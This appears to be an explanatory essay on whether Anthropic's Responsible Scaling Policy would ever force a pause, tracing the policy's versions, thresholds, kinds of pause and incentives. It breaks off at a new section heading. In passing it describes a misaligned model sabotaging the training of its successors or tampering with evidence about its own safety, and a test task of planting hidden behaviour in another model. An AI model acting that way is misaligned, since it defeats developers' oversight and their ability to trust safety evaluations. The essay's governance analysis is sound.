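# Would Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy actually stop Anthropic?

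## Anthropic, its scaling policy and what a pause can mean

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy that sets out how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, will manage catastrophic risks from its own systems. The company uses "catastrophic risks" to mean the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as threats to human survival or the breakdown of global systems. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and the ninth in July 2026. The early versions committed it not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. A rewrite in February 2026 replaced that commitment with conditions that depend largely on competitors. In November 2026, days after its shares began trading, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

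People who follow Anthropic disagree about whether its Responsible Scaling Policy would ever stop the company. Some of the confusion comes from the word "pause", which people use for at least four different acts.

### A safety company at the frontier

Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it with Daniela Amodei, its president, and five others. It is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before selling shares to the public. Its directors must therefore balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest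 AI model over safety concerns*, that the share sale raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record.

Amodei argues that Anthropic should build the most powerful versions of a technology it fears because the size of the danger depends on how developers build AI, and several of them will build it in any case. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, argues that refusing to build would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states, while building too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" is to build carefully, succeed commercially, and so push other companies to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says this should work because other companies adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and because talented people prefer employers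 with responsible practices. When recruits join because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

That is one executive's testimony about recruiting, and it is hard to check. Firmer evidence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, which Anthropic (2026) pointed to when it announced version 3.0. But publishing a framework is much easier than obeying one, so this is weak evidence about whether rivals would copy an actual stop.

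Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for whoever is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's good influence depends on staying near the front, every long pause reduces the influence that justified founding the company. Someone who fully accepts this theory therefore has a reason, apart from money, to expect few long pauses.

### Thresholds, safeguards and if-then commitments

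An AI model of this kind consists mainly of a vast collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the long first stage, computers adjust them using an enormous amount of text and other data until the model has acquired general knowledge and skill. Later stages train it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's protections, so the policy covers theft as well as misuse by customers.

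Anthropic can use a trained model internally or release it to the public. In internal use, its own staff and automated systems run the model, for instance to write code, carry out research or help build the next model. In a public release, customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on machines that Anthropic controls. Anthropic can also limit a release to a few trusted organisations.

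Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from causing harm, such as filters that block help with weapons, security around the weights, and monitoring of what the model does. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use such weapons. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to devise and deploy new weapons of these kinds without recruiting a world-leading specialist. The policy suggests there may be hundreds of such specialists. Another threshold covers models that people rely on so heavily, and that have so much access, that they could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage.

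The remaining threshold, for automated research and development, matters most for the argument about pausing. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons plausibly related to automated research. Doubling the pace is harder than it sounds because gains multiply. If more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold, and fitting two such years into one would bring an 81-fold gain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

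The original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a given level of ability, the company could not proceed until it had a given set of protections in place. This approach was attractive in 2023 because people did not have to agree on when dangerous abilities would arrive. Language models were then little more than chat programs, but people who expected very different futures could still agree on what should happen if a model became able to help build a biological weapon.

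Anthropic sorted the protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets that grow stricter as models grow more capable. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, and first applied ASL-3 in May 2025. The 2026 rewrite kept the labels for protections already in use. For more capable models, the policy now describes what a developer should be able to argue about the remaining risk instead of listing the controls in advance.

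An if-then commitment can be useful even if it never causes a pause. Anthropic hoped the RSP would be a "forcing function", meaning that staff would build certain safeguards sooner if they knew a model could not launch without them. It credits the policy with speeding up its ASL-3 filters against weapons misuse. The credit may well be deserved, but those safeguards were ready and, by Anthropic's own account, feasible at a reasonable cost, so the episode doesn't show what the company would have done if they had been a year late.

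The "if" half has caused trouble too, because a rule works much less automatically when the people applying it cannot tell whether its condition holds. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to establish that it was high. Slower laboratory studies did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies finished. In such cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

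### Four acts called a pause

The acts below differ in what they interrupt. Each row assumes that Anthropic does that one thing and nothing more.

| Act | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Not training a new model | The creation of new weights, and so every later use of that model | Sales and internal use of existing models, and research on how to build better ones |
| Not using a trained model internally | That model's work on the company's code, research and future models | The same work by older models, and the risk that someone steals the new weights |
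| Not releasing a trained model | Customers' access, misuse by customers, and income from the model | Internal use, training of the next model, and the risk of theft |
| Withdrawing a released model | Further use by customers | Internal use, training of the next model, and the effects of whatever customers have already done |

News coverage of the November 2026 delay conflated delaying training with delaying release. Ortutay reported that Anthropic was delaying the training of a model. Eadicicco (2026), in the CNN story *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Fortune*, had a similar headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A training delay probably delays release too, since a model must be trained before it can be released. But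 a release delay need not delay training, because a company can hold back a finished model for months while its researchers use it every day and train its successor. Customers might not notice a training delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that the Claude models already on sale stayed available.

Which pause would help depends on the danger. For weapons misuse by people with modest skills, keeping the model inside the company removes most of the problem, because the threat comes from large numbers of users getting access to a model whose protections fail. With a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, a release pause may miss the main risk. Anthropic expects sabotage to be a danger first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about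 its own safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, one of the assessments that the policy requires every three to six months, judges catastrophe from misaligned behaviour in customers' hands unlikely compared with catastrophe from internal use. If that judgement is right, an announcement that Anthropic has held back a model from the public is no reassurance about sabotage unless the company also limits what the model does in-house.

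Anthropic treats internal use as a separate step. The August report covers a review held before a model is used internally. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that in November the company added a 14-day wait before it may use a new model to improve future ones. Two weeks is short, but the wait applies to a step required for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors.

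The July 2026 policy gives the least attention to withdrawing a model that customers already use. Its commitments to delay concern "AI development and deployment", and no separate clause covers withdrawal. The closest provision is a reporting duty that applies when part of Anthropic's justification for going ahead is that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway. In that case, its Risk Report must discuss what benefit there is in maintaining its existing models.

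Amodei seems to reserve "pausing" for a halt to AI development as such, so in his terms a company can put off a training run for weeks and still oppose a pause. In September he wrote that "pacing" the frontier does not mean halting training. In the November essay announcing the delay, he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

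### Who decides

Amodei, as chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) together make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company will train or release. The RSO is the employee who carries out the policy, approves the relevant decisions and settles how to interpret the text. The seven-seat board of directors approves changes to the policy. The five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no financial stake in Anthropic. They elect three of the directors and nominate a fourth, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

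Ordinarily, then, the two people who would have to order a stop also judge whether the conditions for one have been met.

### Ulysses at the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it and live, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to pull the ropes tighter if he begs to be let go. Philosophers and economists call it precommitment when people restrict their own later choices because they expect to choose badly. It works for Ulysses because he gives the order before the song starts, and because his crew can't hear the song or his pleas.

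An AI company might be tempted to break its scaling policy because it has a finished model worth billions, or because a rival is about to launch one. Its managers will have reasons to carry on, and some of those reasons may be good, but a policy written years earlier is supposed to hold anyway.

The comparison with Ulysses fits the RSP only in part. Ulysses had been told exactly what danger he would meet and where. Anthropic wrote its policy for risks that were not yet present and might emerge quickly, so a rigid rule had a fair chance of restricting the wrong things and hindering the company's response to dangers nobody foresaw. That is a serious argument for a flexible policy, but the more flexible the policy is, the less it constrains Anthropic. Anthropic calls the RSP a living document, and under its terms a new version may take effect on the day the company publishes it. If its board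 agrees, Anthropic can therefore revise the policy while under the pressure the policy was meant to resist.

Precommitment also differs from willingness to stop. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the RSP does not require it. But a voluntary pause is evidence of what the company's leaders believed at the time, and their successors might believe something else. Amodei presented the November delay this way, as a higher standard Anthropic had chosen to set itself rather than a response to any particular incident.

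One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the same managers, with the same facts and the same competitors, but no policy. If they would have stopped anyway, the policy did not cause the stop, though it may have helped earlier by getting safeguards built. For the policy to cause a stop, a condition written down beforehand must come true, and the people in charge must acknowledge it. The policy must then require a particular act, such as halting a training run or recalling a product, and they must carry it out without first amending the requirement or interpreting it away. For each version of the RSP, and for Anthropic's conduct under it, we should therefore ask under what conditions the written policy, rather than a fresh decision by management, would cause a stop.

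## What each version of the policy says about pausing

The nine versions of the policy contain three different rules about pausing. Anthropic introduced the first in 2023, the second in October 2024, and the third in February 2026. The other versions kept the existing rule.

| Version | What triggers the duty | What Anthropic must do | Is the duty unconditional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Tests show that a model is close to the next safety level, and the protections for that level are not ready | Pause training, or delay use and release, until they are ready | Almost: there is an exception for an extreme emergency |
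| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Anthropic cannot show that a model is safely below a threshold, and the stronger safeguards are late | Adopt equally strong interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | Mostly: a footnote lets Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if a rival is reckless |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model crosses the automated R&D threshold, and there is strong evidence that rivals are either well behind or well protected | Delay development and deployment until the risk is contained, or until Anthropic's protections match its rivals' | No |
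| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0; in other cases Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing | No |

### 2023: stop when safeguards fall behind

When Anthropic announced version 1.0, it wrote that the ASL system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if its models outgrow its safety procedures. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the UK government, uses the same words. In the policy itself, Anthropic used slightly stronger wording instead, writing that following the scheme meant it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the next level. A footnote defined scaling as making AI systems more capable, whether through more computing power or better algorithms, so Anthropic could not have claimed to be pausing if it had stopped buying chips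 but kept improving its algorithms.

The policy set out how a pause would start. Anthropic would test its models every three months and whenever their "effective compute" had risen fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model of that quality would have needed if training methods had not improved. The company aimed to design tests that gave a warning at about a sixth of the level that worried it. A model that just missed the warning could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be at only two-thirds of that level.

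If a test gave a warning and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would stop training and assess how dangerous the model was. If it concluded that the test had been set too cautiously, it would write a new test, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

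Containment measures, which were mostly meant to prevent theft, determined whether training could continue. Separate deployment measures, mostly meant to prevent misuse, determined whether customers or Anthropic's own staff could use the model. A missing misuse filter could therefore delay release and internal use without stopping training.

The 2023 policy listed five sample tasks for testing whether a model could operate dangerously on its own, such as planting a hidden behaviour in another company's language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed half the tasks. These rules left less to managers' judgment than anything in the later versions. But Anthropic described the five tasks as placeholders and was still developing its tests for biological weapons, so much of the trigger did not yet exist. Anthropic still expected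 the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

In the policy, Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary, or a long delay between training a model and releasing it. Its partners would keep access to the models they already had, so a pause would not have cut off the company's existing income. The promise was sensible, because a company that would run out of money during a pause probably won't pause. But Anthropic did not say how large a reserve it would keep or how long a pause it should be able to survive. It also did not commit to reporting on this, so outsiders had no way to check whether it was keeping the promise.

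This early commitment had an exception from the first day, though it is often described as having none. Anthropic wrote that in an extreme emergency "we could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI would help to stop it. The company would consult governments first and, as far as possible, make its case in public. The exception was too narrow to cover an ordinary competitor with poor safeguards, and a footnote ruled out treating other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. The board also had the power to amend the whole document from the start.

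### 2024 and 2025: interim measures before a stop

Version 2.1 opens by describing the policy as a public commitment by Anthropic "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 repeats this description. The detailed rules for safeguards that are not ready in time date from version 2.0 and are unchanged in version 2.2.

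Under the 2023 policy, a test had to give a warning before anything happened. Version 2.0 moved the burden of proof to Anthropic, which had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold or else treat the model as having crossed it. That should have made the trigger more sensitive, since doubt now counted against carrying on as before. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough, and there was no longer a fixed list of tests to compare their decision with.

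Crossing a threshold did not immediately trigger a pause either. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the same two people could approve interim measures that gave equal assurance but were quicker to set up, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network. Under a footnote, they were to choose, from the measures that were safe enough, the ones that changed least for customers. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security.

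This is the clearest instruction to withdraw a released model in any version of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic expected that withdrawal would mostly be unnecessary, and it would first have stopped supplying the model to new customers. But the 2024 text also says that "stronger restrictions should rarely be necessary" because interim protections would be available.

The pause in training limited how capable new models could become. If Anthropic had a model that needed ASL-3 security but did not yet have that security in place, it could start training another model, but it had to compare the two during training and stop when the new one became as capable as the first. Training could resume once Anthropic had implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard and established that it was sufficient. Read literally, the rule might let Anthropic keep the existing model by using interim measures, but those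 measures would not allow it to train a more capable one. Anthropic could still train weaker models and continue research, so the rule was considerably narrower than the 2023 commitment to pause "scaling".

Only security could hold up training in this way. A footnote in version 2.2 states that meeting the ASL-3 Security Standard was "alone sufficient to continue training", even if Anthropic's protections against misuse fell short. That is reasonable for misuse by customers, but less reasonable for sabotage by a misaligned model inside the company. From version 2.1, Anthropic partly addressed the second risk by promising a separate written case about misalignment for models that could do the work of a junior researcher.

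The instructions for late safeguards also cover only ASL-3, which Anthropic first applied in May 2025. After that, ASL-4 was the next level that could have caused a pause, but the policy had no comparable procedure for being late with its safeguards. The policy still included a general promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, and a requirement to describe the safeguards for a higher threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. These are real constraints, but Anthropic would have had to work out what they meant just as they began to restrict its work.

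The undertaking on finances does not appear in the governance section of version 2.0, which replaced the procedural commitments of 2023, or in version 2.2. The change log describes several of the changes to those commitments, but not this removal. The nearest thing to a replacement is a promise to "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses", which is useful but does not provide the money for a pause.

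Anthropic still promised to plan for a pause, but in another form. It would write procedures for incidents, including a pause in training after a model reached a threshold, and run exercises to make sure it was ready. Version 3.0 does not contain that promise.

Like the 2023 commitment, this one had an exception. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower the required safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic overlooked this footnote in version 3.0, where it described the earlier commitments as made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

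### February 2026: plans and recommendations

Version 3.0 has a table that lists separately, for each capability threshold, what Anthropic plans to do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The old policy had a single standard for each threshold, which Anthropic was supposed to meet.

The difference is largest for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about level four of the scale defined by RAND, a research organisation. The developer should also be able to argue that its own employees could not misuse the model and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of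 all critical development work, assess its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to make the arguments it recommends.

Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones may set the pace. For the lower weapons threshold and for sabotage, it expects to meet the recommended standard anyway but does not guarantee it. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

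Many of Anthropic's own plans come from a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public goals rather than "hard commitments". If it misses one, it has to report the failure, but it does not have to stop.

Version 3 contains two duties to delay. Both appear in an appendix about competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated R&D threshold.

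Anthropic must delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second situation is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make such an argument. Anthropic must then delay until, as far as it can tell, its protections are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

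These are firm commitments, since Anthropic writes that it "will delay", and they cover development as well as release. But someone has to decide what counts as clear evidence, a strong argument or a significant lead. Anthropic acknowledges in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

Whatever competitors do, neither duty would apply to a model that could help people build biological weapons but could not automate AI research. In 2025, reaching a weapons threshold could stop a training run. In Version 3.0, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse. The natural way to keep that promise would be to delay a new model until its filters were ready, but the policy does not spell this out. Anthropic may also depart from the protections described in its Risk Reports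 if it tracks and reports the change.

Anthropic told investors in a November 2026 filing that it had met the automated R&D threshold. Zinner points out that Anthropic had judged the day before, in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about future models. The duty that applies when Anthropic is in the lead covers models it "will imminently develop", so the duty's first condition may well be met already. Whether Anthropic must delay would then depend on what it knows about its rivals.

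### April 2026: the freedom to pause

In April 2026, Anthropic spelled out its freedom to pause in the appendix of version 3.1. It also wrote there that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even in cases the appendix does not cover. The change log uses weaker wording, that the company "may consider" pausing. On its policy page, Anthropic said that it had always been free to pause under version 3 and was only making this clearer.

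That explanation is right, and it means the addition changed little. Any company may stop work on its own product, so Anthropic could have paused even if it had never written a policy.

A duty is different because other people can tell when the company has broken it. If Anthropic had continued a training run while its security was below the required standard, an employee who knew this could have reported a breach of version 2.2 through the company's channel for noncompliance. Under version 3.1, the company might find a serious flaw in a model, and its managers might spend an afternoon discussing a pause and decide against it. If none of the duties in the appendix applied, they would have complied with version 3.1 because they strongly considered pausing, and an employee who thought they had decided badly would have no breach to report.

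The new wording still has some use, because anyone at Anthropic who wants a pause can now cite it. Without it, a manager might have argued that the appendix was a complete list of reasons to pause. Judging by Amodei's account, Anthropic used the freedom to pause for other reasons in the training delay of November 2026.

Anthropic's change log lists no changes to the rules on pausing in versions 3.2 and 3.3. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the latest confirmed version, has the same wording on pausing as version 3.1. However, Anthropic revised the definition of the automated R&D threshold in version 3.4, as it had in April. Both duties to delay depend on that definition, so the company can change when they apply without rewording the duties themselves.

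## The view that the commitment would hold

Some people who wrote and applied the early versions of the policy argued that a public, written promise would stop Anthropic if necessary. They said the promise makes it harder for managers to continue when the policy requires a stop, and changes what staff work on long before a dangerous model exists. Their argument was about the 2023 and 2024 versions, so it applies less strongly to the current policy.

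### A pause with an end condition

Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped to draft its RSP, made an early version of this argument in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023). Campaigners were then calling for a general pause in AI development. Hubinger welcomed the pressure but thought the demand was too vague for a company or a government to act on. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop presumably has some idea of when it should end, so they should ask companies to write that condition into their scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company would stop scaling when tests found a specified dangerous ability, and resume once it met set targets for safety and security.

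Hubinger also explained why companies might agree to this. The strictest limits apply only to future models, and companies give up possible future value more readily than value they already have. That is probably true, but it should worry anyone relying on the promise. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the value is no longer in the future, and a company that agreed because the loss was distant has to accept all of it.

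The end condition was the hard part. Hubinger thought researchers could already test reliably what a model is able to do, provided they first trained it to try its best at the task, but not yet what it would choose to do. For models that might be capable of taking control from humans, he therefore wanted companies to leave an explicit gap in their policies and fill it later with tests of whether developers understood their models' inner workings. If the research wasn't ready in time, scaling would stay blocked, and the company would have to move resources into that research.

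Hubinger expected companies to adopt policies first and governments to then turn them into law. He thought governments were good at dealing with a reckless 20% of an industry once the other 80% had accepted a standard. A reader who reviewed the post at the start of 2025 saw no likely path to that 80% if powerful AI arrived soon, and doubted that voluntary policies would make any company pause alone until it was reasonably safe. Hubinger replied that regulation had always been the second step he described.

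His post is therefore a good argument for designing pauses this way, but a much weaker one for expecting Anthropic to pause without a law to support it. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that safety-focused discussions had yet to gain meaningful traction with the federal government.

### How a promise might work inside the company

Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic who ran its pre-training, defended the stronger claim in a May 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. His account and Hubinger's suggest how a promise could lead to a pause.

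Anthropic decides what is too dangerous before it has a particular model to sell. Joseph said that the company ran its warning tests partway through training Claude 3, and that all its planning for that model depended on the results. A manager who wanted to continue after a bad result would have to argue against an existing rule, which is harder than proposing a convenient one during a launch.

Because the promise is public, people outside Anthropic can also see when the company breaks it. When a critic questioned whether the 2023 policy made clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and pointed to the bold type on the policy's second page. Replies like this make a breach more damaging to Anthropic, since readers can quote them back to the company.

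The promise also gives staff something to appeal to. An engineer who feels that a training run is unsafe can cite a policy approved by the board and ask a manager to follow the company's own rules, rather than just offer an opinion that the manager can overrule. Joseph said he would refuse to train a model in breach of the RSP, and that if he agreed to, his team would refuse. In his view, anyone who wanted to ignore the policy would need the board, the leadership and the employees to go along.

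Finally, the policy makes safety work a condition of launch, which is the "forcing function" Anthropic hoped for. Joseph said it put the safety teams under the same pressure as the product teams. The company would have to judge its safeguards by whether they worked, not by how much it had spent on them. About once a week, someone from a safety team asked him when the first model needing ASL-3 would arrive, because their deadline depended on a model's abilities rather than a set date.

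The refusals are hypothetical, and Joseph believes in the policy. The weekly questions are better evidence because they describe what people were already doing, though that work was meant to avoid a pause.

Joseph's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked what would happen if that work failed. If the policy required security against state-backed hackers and nobody knew how to provide it, Anthropic would have to choose between a long pause and a weaker policy. Joseph replied that "we should pause" and put every effort into safety and security. If that failed, Anthropic should tell governments and other companies that the danger was imminent and that they should act too. He added that people don't have to follow their incentives.

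This is a clear statement of willingness to stop. But less than two years later, Anthropic faced a version of Wiblin's choice and rewrote the policy before its models reached the higher safety levels. One of its reasons was that RAND had judged the strictest level of security "currently not possible".

Amodei has defended the company's record in more general terms. "I think our commitments have held up pretty well," he said in March 2025, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 two months later, so he was speaking before the policy's first serious test. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. If so, that is evidence that its leaders are willing to make sacrifices, but not that the policy led them to do so.

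### When the promise changes the decision

A simple model separates a company that stops because of its promise from one that would have stopped anyway. Suppose Anthropic has a model whose safeguards are not ready. Let G be what the company gains by continuing instead of waiting, such as revenue and a better position against its rivals. Let H be the harm its leaders expect from continuing, weighted by how much they care about it. Let K be the penalty for visibly breaking the promise, for instance because staff leave or customers lose trust. If we measure all three in the same units, the company pauses when

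H + K > G

The numbers below are invented. In every row, G is 10 and K is 6.

| Expected harm (H) | Without a promise | With a promise | Does the promise change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Continues, since 2 is less than 10 | Continues, since 2 + 6 = 8 | No |
| 6 | Continues, since 6 is less than 10 | Pauses, since 6 + 6 = 12 | Yes |
| 12 | Pauses, since 12 is more than 10 | Pauses, since 12 + 6 = 18 | No |

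With these numbers, the promise matters only when H is between 4 and 10. More generally, H must be between G − K and G. Leaders who are frightened enough will stop without a promise, and those who see almost no danger will accept the penalty and continue.

The middle range may well be the most common case, because the evidence about dangerous abilities is often ambiguous. Wishful thinking also does the most damage there. Leaders who want to launch may persuade themselves that H is 5 when a calmer estimate would be 6. They would still pause because of the promise, since 5 + 6 is 11. If they talked themselves down to 3, they would continue. A promise therefore protects against self-deception only when the penalty is large enough to make up for the underestimate.

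The forcing function works mainly by reducing G, which is what the company loses by waiting for the safeguards. If the safeguards are a year late, G might be 10. If the promise led staff to prepare early and the safeguards are only two weeks late, G might be 1. The company would then pause even if H were only 2 and there were no penalty.

On this view, the best result is a very short delay or none. This makes the view hard to test, because a company could release its models on schedule whether its promise worked well or never mattered.

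### Telling a breach from compliance

The company faces the penalty only if outsiders can tell that it has broken its promise. In the middle row of the table, if there is only an even chance that outsiders will notice, the expected penalty falls from 6 to 3, the total falls to 9, and the company continues.

Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, proposed a demanding standard for the RSP in *The Checklist*, an essay setting out his own views. He imagined another developer adopting a copy of the RSP as binding policy and putting someone in charge who thought worries about advanced AI were mostly nonsense. He called this the LeCun Test, after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing such worries. If the policy is well written, the developer should still behave safely, or at least fail in "a very visible and accountable way".

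Joseph's answers suggest that the 2023 policy would not have passed. Wiblin asked him who decides what words such as "unlikely" and "substantial" mean, and Joseph conceded that a lot depended on staff interpreting the policy in good faith. His biggest worry was weak testing. If researchers don't try hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability, they will report that the model lacks it, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the model was safe or the testing was weak. He said he would feel more comfortable with external auditors, but he knew of no established auditors whom everyone would trust. He thought strict requirements would ultimately need regulation.

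People even disagree about whether Anthropic promised to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say the old policy contained a commitment to pause. But a later comment on *RSPs are pauses done right* quotes Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic as saying that a promise to pause whatever others did "was never the intent" of such policies. If a company can plausibly deny having made a promise, breaking it will do the company less harm.

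### The price of changing the promise first

The argument also works only if changing the promise would hurt Anthropic a lot. Suppose Anthropic can amend the policy before it continues, with a loss of 2 from awkward publicity and unhappy staff. It would prefer that to the loss of 6 from a breach. The total in the middle row is then 6 + 2 = 8, and the company continues without breaking any rule. However large the penalty for a breach is, it can't deter the company more than the loss from an amendment does.

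Joseph thought the consequences of breaking the policy would be serious. He couldn't imagine anyone persuading Anthropic to skip the RSP for one model, even with a lot of money at stake. He also said people should trust Anthropic less if it changed the policy in a way that everyone thought was silly and that actually increased risk.

But he was right to defend amendments that correct a bad test, since a pause caused by a meaningless test would help nobody. A company facing a pause, however, has a strong incentive to conclude that the test was bad. Outsiders often won't be able to tell whether it is correcting a mistake or escaping a promise, and in those cases they can't penalize the escape more than the correction.

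The February 2026 rewrite shows that the consequences of changing its policy were not enough to deter Anthropic. The company did make the change openly. It said that it could have defined the safeguards for the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. An open rewrite is more honest than a quiet redefinition and gives critics something definite to object to, but it still removed the promise.

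### What the view can claim after version 3

Under version 3, Anthropic can usually continue without breaking a promise, so K is close to zero for most decisions about pausing. The exceptions are the two duties to delay that depend on competitors. Otherwise, the company mainly risks embarrassment for missing a public goal or publishing an unconvincing Risk Report.

Anthropic hopes that the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it intends to be ambitious but achievable, will be enough to maintain the pressure on the company to improve its safety measures. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting them.

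The prospect of embarrassment could plausibly lead Anthropic to do this sort of work. Suppose embarrassment is a loss of 1 to the company, again an invented number, and a security project costs half a unit more than Anthropic would otherwise spend. The public goal would then be enough to get the project funded. But if continuing to train a model is worth 10, the same embarrassment would cause a pause only if H were already above 9. Version 3 may therefore be a reasonable way to get safeguards built, even though it is a poor way to make the company stop when they are late.

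Publishing its reasoning may do more to restrain Anthropic. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic has to address any gaps between its own protections and those it recommends for the whole industry. A manager who wants to weaken a safeguard knows that a colleague may have to defend the decision in print. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who might notice what a report leaves out.

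These measures help outsiders see the danger, but a danger is not necessarily a breach of the policy. Anthropic may be complying fully if it honestly reports that a model is risky and explains why it is continuing. The view that the commitment would hold then depends on the report alarming employees, customers or legislators enough that they make it hard for the company to continue, even though it has kept its word.

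## The view that commercial pressure would override it

Critics of the policy expect Anthropic to carry on whenever stopping would be expensive, whatever the policy requires, but they disagree about how this would happen. Some think the company's leaders would knowingly break their promise. Others think the leaders would honestly decide, model after model, that they didn't need to stop, or that people who favour growth would slowly gain more say in the decision. The evidence for each prediction is different.

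### Who holds it, and how strongly

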